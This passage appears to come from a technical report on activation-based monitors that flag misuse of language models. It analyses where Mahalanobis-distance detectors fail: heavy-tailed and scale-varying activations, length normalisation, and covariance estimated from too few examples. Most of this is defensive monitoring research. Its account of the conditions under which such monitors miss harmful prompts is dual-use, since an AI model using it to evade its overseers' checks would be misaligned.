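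Clustering by format and role is also untested. Haider and colleagues' classes differ in topic, sentiment or emotion, so their results don't show whether pasted documents, lines of code and developers' system instructions form separate clusters at the last token. One could test much of this with a chi-square plot for each kind of prompt, using a mean and covariance fitted to other benign prompts. In 4,096 dimensions, this would require either many thousands of prompts or reducing the number of dimensions first, and a good fit after that reduction would not show that the Gaussian assumption holds in the omitted directions.

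## How do heavy tails and uneven variance change what the monitor catches?

Heavy tails harm a distance-based monitor most when all of an activation's coordinates become extreme together. They raise the false alarm rate if the threshold assumes Gaussian activations, and they cause the monitor to miss misuse even after the designer corrects the threshold. Uneven variance does no harm by itself, because the Mahalanobis distance corrects for it exactly. But the distance gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, and the evidence is mixed on whether those directions contain signal or noise.

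### A Gaussian with a varying scale

A simple model of heavy tails starts from a Gaussian and lets the size of the deviation from the mean vary between inputs. A benign activation is

x = μ + √τ g,

where g is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and τ is a positive random number, independent of g, with mean 1. Each input has one value of τ, which applies to all d coordinates. The covariance of x is still Σ, so a designer with unlimited data would fit the correct mean and covariance. But D² is now τ times a chi-square variable. The earlier example, in which half of all prompts had a squared scale of 0.9 and half had 1.1, is one case of this model.

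If d = 4,096 and τ is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the mean of D² is still 4,096, but its standard deviation rises from 91 to 420. About 36% of benign prompts then exceed the chi-square threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, which is about 4,246.

The monitor is this sensitive because the activations have many dimensions. The standard deviation of a chi-square variable is √(2/d) times its mean. For d = 4,096, that is only 2.2% of the mean, much smaller than a 10% variation in τ. In two dimensions, the standard deviation equals the mean, and the same variation in τ raises the false alarm rate only from 5% to 5.1%.

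The designer can restore the false alarm rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more misuse. Suppose harmful activations have the same covariance and variation in scale as harmless ones, but their mean is μ + δ. The shift adds δᵀΣ⁻¹δ to the average D². If τ is constant, the D² of harmful prompts follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, and a designer can calculate the detection rate from it, as *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) explains. If the shift adds 300, this distribution has a mean of 4,396 and a standard deviation of 97, so the monitor catches 94% of harmful prompts at a 5% false alarm rate.

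If τ varies by 10%, a true 5% false alarm rate requires a threshold of about 4,786. Harmful prompts still average 4,396, now with a standard deviation of 421, and the monitor catches only 18% of them. The AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.69, which means the monitor ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably, and no threshold can recover that loss.

| Standard deviation of τ | Benign prompts above the 5% chi-square threshold | Harmful prompts caught at a true 5% false alarm rate |
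|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 94% |
| 2% | 11% | 78% |
| 5% | 25% | 38% |
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 20% | 43% | 10% |

A prompt's scale, τ, largely decides whether the monitor flags it. A harmful prompt with τ = 0.9 has a D² of about 3,990, which is below the benign average, while a benign prompt with τ = 1.2 has a D² of about 4,915 and triggers an alarm. If scale depends on the kind of prompt, most false alarms will affect users who send the kinds with a large scale.

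A linear two-class score is barely affected by the same variation, because it measures the position of x along the single direction w = Σ⁻¹δ, whereas D² adds up 4,096 squared terms that all grow and shrink together. Even a much weaker shift, which adds only 9 to D², puts the harmful mean three standard deviations from the benign mean along w. The linear score then catches 91% of harmful prompts at a 5% false alarm rate, whether τ is constant or varies by 10%. D² catches about 6% even when τ is constant, which is barely better than chance. The linear score has this advantage only for known kinds of misuse, because estimating δ requires harmful examples.

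### How much the scale varies in language models

Kurtosis gives an upper limit on how much τ varies. Under the scale model, every coordinate has a kurtosis of 3(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of τ. Haider and colleagues found an average kurtosis between 3.2 and 4.0 for single coordinates at the last token. If a shared scale caused all of the excess over 3, s would be between 26% and 58%, higher than any value in the table above.

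The excess kurtosis could also come from coordinates that are extreme at different times, which would raise the false alarm rate much less. If 4,096 independent coordinates each had a kurtosis of 4, the false alarm rate at the 5% threshold would be about 9%. A shared scale with s = 10% produces a kurtosis of only 3.03 but a false alarm rate of 36%.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the length of the activation vector, ‖x‖, at the last prompt token in seven language models, using texts from ten collections. In the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, the length varied moderately between prompts. In Gemma, it varied much more at most layers, which they attribute to where that model applies normalisation. In every model, it varied least after the final block.

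Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports that vector lengths are tightly concentrated in eighteen models, as they would be for a high-dimensional Gaussian with evenly spread variance. But that measurement used only 40 prompts per model, all short questions with one-word answers. A monitor's benign traffic is more like Aparin and Gaintseva's mixture of texts. Monitors that pool tokens must also handle larger differences in length within each prompt. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found extremely long vectors, especially at the first token, in all the Llama, Phi and Qwen models it examined.

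Neither result measures τ, because length and τ can vary separately. If the mean vector is ten times as long as a typical deviation from it, a 10% change in τ changes ‖x‖ by only about 0.05%. Length can also vary a lot when activations are exactly Gaussian, if a few directions hold most of the variance. For a Gaussian, the standard deviation of the squared distance from the mean is √(2/PR) times its average, where PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which counts the directions that hold an appreciable share of the variance. On story openings, Guda found an average participation ratio of about 22 across ten models, after removing the direction of the predicted token. For a Gaussian with this ratio, the squared distance would have a standard deviation of about 30% of its average. D² would still follow the chi-square distribution, because it rescales each direction by its variance.

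The estimate of 22 comes from fewer than 100 prompts and is probably too low, but it shows why variation in length alone is weak evidence of heavy tails.

### Evidence from image models

The most detailed study of length and the Mahalanobis distance, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), tries to explain why the distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others that are equally accurate. It uses the design of Lee and colleagues, with one mean per class and a shared covariance, on networks trained to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The test images came from NINCO, which contains none of those categories. At a 5% false alarm rate, the distance missed 58.2% of them on a network called SwinV2-B. It missed 31.3% on a vision transformer (ViT) trained with a recipe called augreg, although the ViT was the less accurate classifier.

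If the features were Gaussian, the squared length of a feature vector would have mean tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖², where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. Its variance would be Σᵢ(2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ), where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th axis and μᵢ is the mean's component along it. When the variance of the squared length is small relative to the square of its mean, Chebyshev's inequality implies that nearly all vectors have almost the same length.

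The formula depends on how evenly the variance is spread, so Müller and Hein also drew samples from the fitted Gaussians. The samples varied little in length, while SwinV2's real features varied strongly, both within and between classes, and their lengths had heavy tails. This comparison is better evidence against the Gaussian than variation in length alone, because the samples are drawn using the fitted means and covariance.

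Quantile plots supported the finding. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means from the features, divided by the standard deviation and compared the result with a standard normal distribution along three directions. Features from the SwinV2 and DeiT3 networks had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while those from the augreg network were close to Gaussian.

They also measured how far each class departs from the shared covariance. For class i with covariance Σᵢ, the score is the average of (uᵀAu)² over all directions u, where

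A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2).

When the axes are rescaled so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, uᵀAu is the difference between the class's variance along u and 1. The score averages the square of this difference over directions, then over classes. SwinV2 scored 0.26, a typical difference of about 51%, and the augreg network scored 0.05, or about 22%. A class whose variance was 51% above the shared variance in every direction would also score 0.26, so differences in scale between classes directly affect the score.

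These differences affected which images the detector flagged. For SwinV2, images with long feature vectors received large distances and images with short ones received small distances, whether or not they belonged to an ImageNet category. Müller and Hein then rescaled the feature vectors of images outside the ImageNet categories and left the others unchanged. The detector caught every outside image when they doubled the vectors' length, but it missed every one when they halved it, and it also accepted the zero vector as normal.

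Simple synthetic images, such as a single flat colour, tend to produce short feature vectors, so the detector often accepted them. A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images. Out of 17 such tests, SwinV2 failed ten and a CLIP-based ViT failed fourteen.

### Dividing by length

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length, leaving only its direction, both when fitting the means and covariance and when scoring a new image. The quantile plots moved closer to a Gaussian, and SwinV2's class-variance score fell from 0.26 to 0.12. SwinV2 and the CLIP-based ViT now passed all 17 synthetic tests, as did ConvNeXtV2, which had failed five.

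The table gives the share of foreign images missed at a 5% false alarm rate, averaged over five datasets. All the networks listed except ResNet50 were first trained on a larger image collection.

| Image network | Class-variance score, before → after | Images missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6% → 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8% → 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0% → 21.0% |
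| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2% → 38.2% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7% → 28.3% |
| ResNet50 | – | 49.5% → 52.0% |
| Average of 44 networks | – | 42.5% → 34.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were ResNet50 and two augreg networks, whose activation vectors already varied little in length. The augreg2 network has the same architecture as the augreg one and started from the same checkpoint, but its developers changed the learning rate and image augmentation in the last stage of training. These changes alone made the lengths of its activation vectors vary strongly and doubled the share of foreign images missed.

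The results show that length normalisation usually helps, but they are weaker evidence for Müller and Hein's explanation. ConvNeXtV2-B departs from the shared covariance nearly as much as SwinV2-B does, yet its plain distance missed slightly fewer images than the near-Gaussian augreg network's did. Normalisation also makes the tails lighter, the class covariances more alike and the score less dependent on length at the same time, so we can't attribute the improvement to the Gaussian assumption alone.

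Normalisation also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. At the 5% false-alarm rate, the SwinV2 images that the detector wrongly rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. If every image were equally likely to be rejected, they would come from about 900. For a language model monitor, a similar improvement would spread false alarms across more kinds of benign request.

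*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several layers of an image network. It normalises each layer's features separately, joins them into one vector and fits a single covariance, stabilised by shrinkage. The joint covariance can reveal an image whose features are ordinary at each layer but unusual in combination.

### When length carries information

If the scale √τ multiplies the whole activation, so that x = √τ(μ + g), normalising x by its length ‖x‖ removes the variation in τ exactly. In the model at the start of this discussion, the scale multiplies only the deviation from the mean, so normalisation removes little of that variation when the mean is much longer than the deviation.

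Subtracting the mean, rescaling by the covariance and then dividing by length would also remove τ in that case, but every input would then have the same D², so D² could not be used to tell them apart. A one-class detector therefore has to keep either the length of the deviation or its direction relative to a fixed reference point.

Simon and colleagues' results on equalising token lengths suggest that some variation affects the whole vector, at least when tokens from many positions are pooled.

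Dividing by length also discards any signal in the length. A harmful activation that points in the same direction as a benign one but is twice as long will get the same score. Aparin and Gaintseva's results suggest that this loss is small for some concepts. They trained linear probes to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given the raw hidden state and probes given the hidden state divided by its length were almost equally accurate, while probes given only the length were close to chance.

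Their concepts do not include misuse such as hacking. Length does affect the model's behavior. When they pushed hidden states strongly toward a concept, making the altered vectors 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the measures of the intended effect by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Length might therefore help detect inputs that disrupt the model, such as strings of random characters, even if it cannot separate toxic text from polite text.

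Normalisation makes detection worse in some tests of image networks. With ResNet50, it raised the share of missed images from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three datasets least similar to ImageNet, but lowered it from 69.9% to 61.0% on NINCO, which is harder.

In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) vary the strength of normalisation by dividing each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β, which changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β) and keeps its direction. β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 gives every vector a length of 1. They tried values from −2 to 2, and the best one varied widely between networks and datasets. It was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

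On twelve image transformers, the plain distance missed an average of 37.2% of foreign images at a 5% false alarm rate. Normalising to unit length reduced this to 36.0%, a much smaller gain than the 7.6 points Müller and Hein found over a wider range of networks. On two of the twelve, both ViTs, normalising raised the miss rate by about three points.

Janiak and colleagues also proposed choosing β from normal data alone. They multiply the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a point's near neighbours differ from it, by the rate at which variance falls from the largest direction to the smallest. They then pick the β at which this product has its most pronounced peak or trough. The rule is useful to a monitor designer who has no harmful examples, but it lowered the average share missed to 35.3%, less than one point below the result for unit length.

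### Uneven variance alone is harmless

Many language model activations have far more variance in some directions than in others. The exact Mahalanobis distance is unaffected, because it does not change under any invertible linear map. Suppose we replace x by y = Bx + c, where B is an invertible matrix. The mean becomes Bμ + c and the covariance becomes BΣBᵀ. The new squared distance is

(B(x − μ))ᵀ (BΣBᵀ)⁻¹ B(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Bᵀ(Bᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ B⁻¹B (x − μ) = D².

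In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.25, the point (0, 2) had a D² of 16. Multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000 raises its variance to 250,000 and moves the point to (0, 2,000), but D² is still 16 (2,000²/250,000). For the same reason, an outlier dimension that is large at every prompt does no harm if the designer knows the true mean and covariance.

Euclidean distance lacks this property, and the difference can be large for text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, each represented by an embedding (a vector for the whole passage). Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups far better.

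Length normalisation is also sensitive to the choice of scale, which creates a risk for language models that doesn't arise with the plain distance. Suppose one outlier coordinate has a value of about 1,000 and the other 4,095 have mean 0 and variance 1. The others together have a length of about 64, so the full vector has a length of about 1,002, almost all of it from the outlier. If the outlier varies by 10% between prompts, dividing by length multiplies all the other coordinates by a factor that also varies by about 10%. Their squared scale then varies by about 20%, so normalisation introduces the kind of variation in scale it was meant to remove.

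Guda reports that massive activations stay roughly constant between prompts. If so, dividing by them would do little harm. A designer could also reduce the risk by subtracting each coordinate's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, and adding back a suitably scaled mean before normalising.

### Signal or noise in the smallest directions

Every direction contributes equally to the average benign D², so the 100 directions with the most variance, out of 4,096, account for only about 2% of it, whatever their share of the total variance.

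Whether this weighting helps depends on which directions separate harmful activations from ordinary ones. Suppose misuse adds 30 to D², all within 100 known directions. A distance computed from those directions alone catches about 61% of the misuse at a 5% false alarm rate. The full distance catches about 10%, because the other 3,996 directions add random variation and no signal. If the increase came from low-variance directions instead, a distance restricted to the 100 highest-variance directions would miss all of it.

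The first detailed evidence favoured low-variance directions for detecting anomalies. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) studied an image network with 512 features, trained on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, and used pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. The nine directions with the most variance accounted for about 70% of the total. A classifier using only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512, while a classifier using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

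The pattern was reversed for detection. The distance had an AUROC of 0.941 using the 503 low-variance directions, 0.881 using the top nine and 0.939 using all 512. A distance from one overall mean, with no class labels, also scored 0.939. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the method succeeds because of information the classifier hardly uses, not for the reason Lee and colleagues gave.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the opposite on a harder task in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their network was trained on the 100 object classes of CIFAR-100, and the foreign images came from CIFAR-10, which has different classes. Foreign and normal images differed clearly in the 120 directions with the most variance but had similar distances in the rest. The remaining directions made up much of the total score and obscured the difference, and the AUROC was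 only 0.75.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that house numbers look very different from photographs of objects, whereas the two CIFAR collections look alike. An unfamiliar kind of image can change activations along directions where they normally barely vary, which an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object may not do. By analogy, a jailbreak full of random characters might show up in the low-variance directions, while a plainly worded request for hacking help might not.

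Janiak and colleagues found that the directions needed for detection also depend on the network. They removed directions from either end of the variance ranking and measured detection again. Some networks came close to their best performance with only the top few directions, while others needed most of the directions. One ViT performed best when the distance relied mainly on low-variance directions. A large average difference between normal and foreign images did not guarantee good detection, because the scores could still vary too much to separate the two groups.

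Guda's results suggest that the low-variance directions in a language model's activations could give a monitor both signal and noise. Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token and the highest-variance directions, then examined the remaining dimensions, which were more than 99% of the total. Prompts of the same kind were no easier to group together in this low-variance remainder, and were if anything slightly harder. That suggests the remainder would add noise to a monitor looking for a topic or intention. But scrambling it at one early layer changed the model's predictions far more than rotating the high-variance directions did, so it contains information the model uses. Guda did not test whether the remainder helps to detect misuse.

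### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the distance that all classes have in common. They compute the usual squared distance to each class, MDₖ, with a shared covariance Σ. They also fit one Gaussian to all the normal data, ignoring class labels, and compute the squared distance MD₀ from its mean with its covariance Σ₀. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

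RMDₖ = MDₖ − MD₀,

and an input's score is the smallest value over the classes. Apart from a constant, RMDₖ is −2 times the logarithm of the ratio between the input's density under class k and its density under the overall Gaussian. A high score means that the input fits the normal data as a whole much better than it fits any particular class.

In the earlier example, two clusters are centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the overall variance is 10. At 0, between the clusters, the distance to the nearest class is 9 and the overall distance is 0, so the relative score is 9. At the centre of a cluster, the relative score is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The relative distance therefore correctly ranks the point between the clusters as more unusual than a cluster centre, which a single Gaussian failed to do.

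The subtraction also removes most of the dimensions from the score. Σ₀ equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means, and K means can differ in at most K − 1 directions. If we rescale the axes so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, MDₖ and MD₀ have identical terms in every other direction, so those terms cancel. With ten kinds of benign request and 4,096 dimensions, at most nine directions affect the score. A scale shared by all coordinates then distorts the score far less, because the thousands of terms that grew and shrank together have cancelled.

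The monitor cannot detect misuse that differs from benign prompts only in the directions that cancel, such as the directions that were useful in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. The score also depends on how the designer divides benign prompts into classes. With a single class, MDₖ and MD₀ are equal and the score is always zero, so this method cannot be used in a detector that treats all benign prompts as one class.

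In Ren and colleagues' tests, the relative distance helped most when the network had not been trained further on the task. The table gives AUROC. The language test runs BERT, an older language model, on requests to a virtual assistant, including some of kinds the assistant doesn't support.

| Network and task | Further training on the task | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, assistant requests | No | 0.755 | 0.920 |
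| BERT, assistant requests | Yes | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | No | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT trained on DNA, unfamiliar bacteria | No | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| BERT trained on DNA, unfamiliar bacteria | Yes | 0.559 | 0.720 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that further training removes features that do not help tell the classes apart, leaving less for the subtraction to correct. The DNA task is an exception, and the plain distance was also unstable there. For a smaller network trained from scratch, the plain distance's AUROC peaked at 0.66 early in training and fell to 0.53 by the end, although the network's accuracy on its own task improved. The relative distance became steady as the accuracy did.

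Later image results suggest that the relative distance and length normalisation partly correct the same weakness. On Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the relative distance missed 49.2% of NINCO images at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 53.8% for the plain distance. With length normalisation, the relative distance lost this advantage, missing 43.2% compared with 42.9% for the plain distance. The untrained rows of the table are the closer comparison for a chat model, because it has not been trained to sort benign requests into a monitor designer's classes. On that evidence, a designer who can label benign prompts by type has good reason to try the relative distance, though misuse requests that closely resemble one of the benign types will still receive a low score.

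## How many examples are needed to estimate the covariance?

A designer has to estimate the mean and covariance of benign activations from a limited number of prompts. If activations are exactly Gaussian, so that estimation is the only source of error, about ten examples per dimension are enough for D² to rank prompts almost as well as it would with the true covariance. But to get the intended false alarm rate from a chi-square table, the designer needs closer to a thousand per dimension, or about four million prompts for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

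### Fewer examples than dimensions

From n activations x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄, the designer computes the sample covariance

S = (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

The n deviations from the average add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions, and the rank of S is at most n − 1. If n is no larger than d, the sample variance is zero in at least one direction, so S has no inverse. The distance is then undefined, because computing D² would require dividing by zero.

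*High dimensionality* (2019) describes how to get round this by computing the distance only within the n − 1 directions that the examples cover. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, there are 199 such directions. If misuse shifts activations in a random direction, they capture on average only 5% of the shift's squared length. The scores are also hard to interpret. Every example used in the fit gets a D² of 198, while fresh benign prompts average only about 10 if the variance is spread evenly, because most of their deviation lies in the ignored directions.

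Min and colleagues' 200 examples were enough for their detector because it estimates a full covariance only for the layer scores, of which there are at most 48. Elsewhere it uses only variances, which can be estimated from far fewer examples than there are dimensions.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Having more examples than dimensions makes S invertible but not accurate. The error depends mainly on the dimension ratio γ = d/n. Suppose the true covariance is the identity matrix, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of S, which are the sample variances along its own uncorrelated axes, should then all be 1. Instead, when d and n are both large, they spread out according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has density

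p(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ), between λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = (1 + √γ)².

With two examples per dimension (γ = 0.5), the sample variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. With ten they range from 0.47 to 1.73, and with a hundred from 0.81 to 1.21. If γ is above 1, the examples do not cover every direction, and a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero (*Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, 2026).

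The spread is surprising because each entry of S is accurate, with a typical error of only about 0.01 at 8,192 examples. *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (El Karoui and Kösters, 2018) points out that even the largest error in any entry shrinks to zero as the data grow, while the eigenvalues stay far from the true ones. The small errors in millions of entries combine, and the eigenvectors of S lie along the directions in which they combine most strongly. *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (El Karoui, 2010) gives the example of the direction with the smallest sample variance. The variance in S is about (1 − √γ)² in that direction, but fresh data have a variance of 1 there, as in every other direction.

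According to *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019), neither the sample eigenvectors nor the sample eigenvalues converge to the true ones when d and n grow together. A spread of sample variances is therefore weak evidence that the true variances differ. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Marchenko–Pastur range as a baseline for the eigenvalues that noise alone would produce in a model's activations. At γ = 0.5, a single higher-variance direction produces an eigenvalue clearly above this range only if its true variance is more than about 1.7 times that of the others.

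The law takes a different form for real activations because their variance is very uneven. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (Lolas, 2020) gives the general version, which applies to almost any true covariance. The simple version is enough for D², because rescaling the axes to make the true covariance the identity leaves D² unchanged. Uneven variance therefore does not affect the estimation error in D². Even if most of the variance lies in 22 of the 4,096 directions, estimating D² still requires enough examples for all 4,096.

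### Distances come out too large

D² uses the inverse of S, so it divides by the sample variances. These average 1, but their reciprocals do not. At γ = 0.5, a sample variance of 0.09 multiplies a squared offset by about 12, while one of 2.9 multiplies it by 0.34, so the directions with underestimated variance dominate the sum. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, give the exact average of the inverse for Gaussian data. When d and n are large, it is

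average of S⁻¹ ≈ Σ⁻¹/(1 − γ).

Fresh benign prompts therefore have an average D² of about d/(1 − γ) instead of d. For d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the average is about 8,192, twice its value under the true covariance.

El Karoui found the same error in finance. An investor who wants the safest mix of 100 shares and estimates their covariance from a year of daily returns has about 250 observations, so γ = 0.4. The calculation tends to select combinations of shares that happened to vary little that year, so the portfolio's estimated variance is about 40% too low.

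The examples used in the fit do not show the inflation. Their squared distances always add up to (n − 1)d, whatever the distribution, because

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(xᵢ − x̄) = tr(S⁻¹ · (n − 1)S) = (n − 1)d.

With 8,192 examples, the average D² of the examples used in the fit is 4,095.5, almost exactly what the chi-square distribution predicts. Each example increases the sample variance in its own direction, which reduces its own D². If an example would have had a D² of q as a fresh prompt, its D² as part of the fit is approximately q/(1 + q/n), which is 4,096 when q and n are both 8,192.

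*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the exact distribution of the fitted distances, which follow a beta distribution with parameters d/2 and (n − d − 1)/2 once multiplied by n/(n − 1)². In this example, the fitted distances have a standard deviation of 64, compared with 91 for the chi-square distribution. A threshold set at their 99th percentile would be about 4,244. The distances of fresh benign prompts average 8,192 with a standard deviation of 256, so the threshold is about 15 standard deviations below their average and the monitor would flag practically all of these prompts.

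A threshold from the chi-square table fails in the same way unless the sample is very large. The table below shows what happens when a designer uses the textbook threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, which is about 4,310 for activations with 4,096 dimensions.

| Examples in the fit | γ | Average D² of fresh benign prompts | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 8,192 | Almost 100% |
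| 40,960 | 0.1 | 4,551 | 99% |
| 81,920 | 0.05 | 4,312 | 50% |
| 204,800 | 0.02 | 4,180 | 8% |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 4,137 | 3% |
| 4,096,000 | 0.001 | 4,100 | 1.1% |

Multiplying every D² by 1 − γ corrects the average but not the spread. With 8,192 examples, the corrected distances average 4,096 but have a standard deviation of 128 instead of 91, so about 5% of benign prompts still exceed the threshold meant to flag 1%.

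For Gaussian data, the exact distribution of a distance computed with the sample covariance is known. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) shows that for complex-valued data it is a beta-prime distribution, not a chi-square. For real-valued data it is a rescaled F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom, which gives a 1% threshold of about 8,810 in this example.

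*Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025), which describes a text classifier, reaches the same result with a different method. The classifier adds each new text to the fitted sample, recomputes the mean and covariance, and compares the resulting distance with the beta distribution. Because the new text is now part of the fit, the beta distribution applies to it exactly if the data are Gaussian. Since q/(1 + q/n) increases with q, this method ranks texts in the same order as the ordinary distance. It therefore corrects the false alarm rate but cannot detect anything that the F threshold would miss.

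### Misuse becomes harder to detect

Even with the right threshold, the estimated covariance makes the ranking worse. Suppose misuse shifts the mean and so adds s to the true D². With the sample covariance, the shift adds about s/(1 − γ). But the standard deviation of benign distances grows faster, from √(2d) to √(2d)/(1 − γ)^(3/2), because it depends on the squares of the inflated reciprocals. The ratio of the two is

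signal-to-noise ratio = (s/√(2d)) · √(1 − γ).

The factor √(1 − γ) reflects the loss from estimating the covariance. It is 0.95 at γ = 0.1, 0.71 at γ = 0.5 and 0.32 at γ = 0.9.

The same factor appears in Hotelling's T² test, which uses a Mahalanobis distance to check whether a group's mean differs from an expected value. *Central limit theorem for Hotelling's T² statistic under large dimension* (2008) proves that the statistic's average contains 1/(1 − γ) and its variance 1/(1 − γ)³. *Testing the equality of multivariate means when p>n* (2019) uses the resulting loss of power to calculate how many coordinates a test should include. If every coordinate adds equally to the signal, the best number of coordinates is half the number of examples.

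The same calculation applies to a one-class monitor. With m coordinates and n examples, the signal grows as m and the noise as √m, so the ratio is proportional to √(m(1 − m/n)), which peaks at m = n/2. A designer with 4,500 examples and 4,096 dimensions would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by about 75% by discarding nearly half the coordinates. If misuse affects only some coordinates, the gain depends on whether the designer keeps the affected ones.

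### The error of a two-class monitor

A two-class monitor that uses LDA estimates its weights as w = S⁻¹(x̄_H − x̄_B), where x̄_H and x̄_B are the average harmful and benign activations and S is the covariance estimated from each class's deviations from its own average. If the designer knows the true means and covariance and sets the threshold halfway between the two classes' mean scores, the monitor flags a share Φ(−Δ/2) of benign prompts and misses the same share of harmful ones. Here Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the true means and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For Δ = 4, both error rates are 2.3%.

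With estimates from n examples, half of them harmful, the error becomes

Φ(−Δ²√(1 − γ) / (2√(Δ² + 4γ))).

The formula above is a special case of a theorem by Wang and Jiang, who define y₁ and y₂ as d divided by the number of examples in each class, and y as y₁y₂/(y₁ + y₂). When the classes are the same size, y₁ = y₂ = 2γ and y = γ, and their result reduces to this formula. El Karoui and Kösters find that the distance between the two class means along w grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and that the variance along w is (Δ² + 4γ)/(1 − γ)³, which gives the same ratio.

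The term 4γ comes from estimating the means, and √(1 − γ) comes from estimating the covariance. Estimating the covariance causes most of the increase in error. At γ = 0.5 and Δ = 4, estimating only the means would raise the error from 2.3% to 3.0%, estimating only the covariance would raise it to 7.9%, and estimating both raises it to 9.1%. As γ approaches 1, the error approaches 50%, the rate for guessing, even though there are more examples than dimensions.

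The next table applies these results to both kinds of monitor. The one-class column uses the earlier example, in which misuse adds 300 to the true D² in 4,096 dimensions, with the threshold set correctly for a 5% false alarm rate. The LDA columns use Δ = 4 and equal classes.

| γ | Misuse caught by D² at 5% false alarms | LDA error | Misuse caught by LDA at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true values known) | 94% | 2.3% | 95% |
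| 0.1 | 92% | 3.0% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.1% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 28% | 12% |

In practice, harmful examples are much scarcer than benign ones. Suppose the designer has 100,000 benign prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, with d = 4,096 and Δ = 4. Because the classes share a covariance, the benign prompts provide most of the data for estimating it, and γ is only 0.04. The larger problem is error in the estimated harmful mean, which adds about 4.1 to every prompt's squared distance from that mean and so makes prompts look less harmful than they are. With the usual threshold halfway between the estimated means, LDA flags 1.4% of benign prompts and misses 9.6% of harmful ones.

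Wang and Jiang correct this bias by adding a constant to the score. A designer who sets the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate doesn't need the correction, since a constant doesn't change the ranking. But estimation error still makes the direction w less accurate. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor would catch 95% of misuse if the means and covariance were known, but it catches 88% with 1,000 harmful examples and 40% with 100. If each class had its own covariance, the designer would need more than 4,096 harmful examples just to invert the harmful class's covariance matrix.

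### The dimension ratio in practice

The table gives γ for common activation sizes, up to the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B.

| Dimension d | 1,000 examples | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | No inverse | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 3,072 | No inverse | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 4,096 | No inverse | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
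| 5,120 | No inverse | No inverse | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 8,192 | No inverse | No inverse | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

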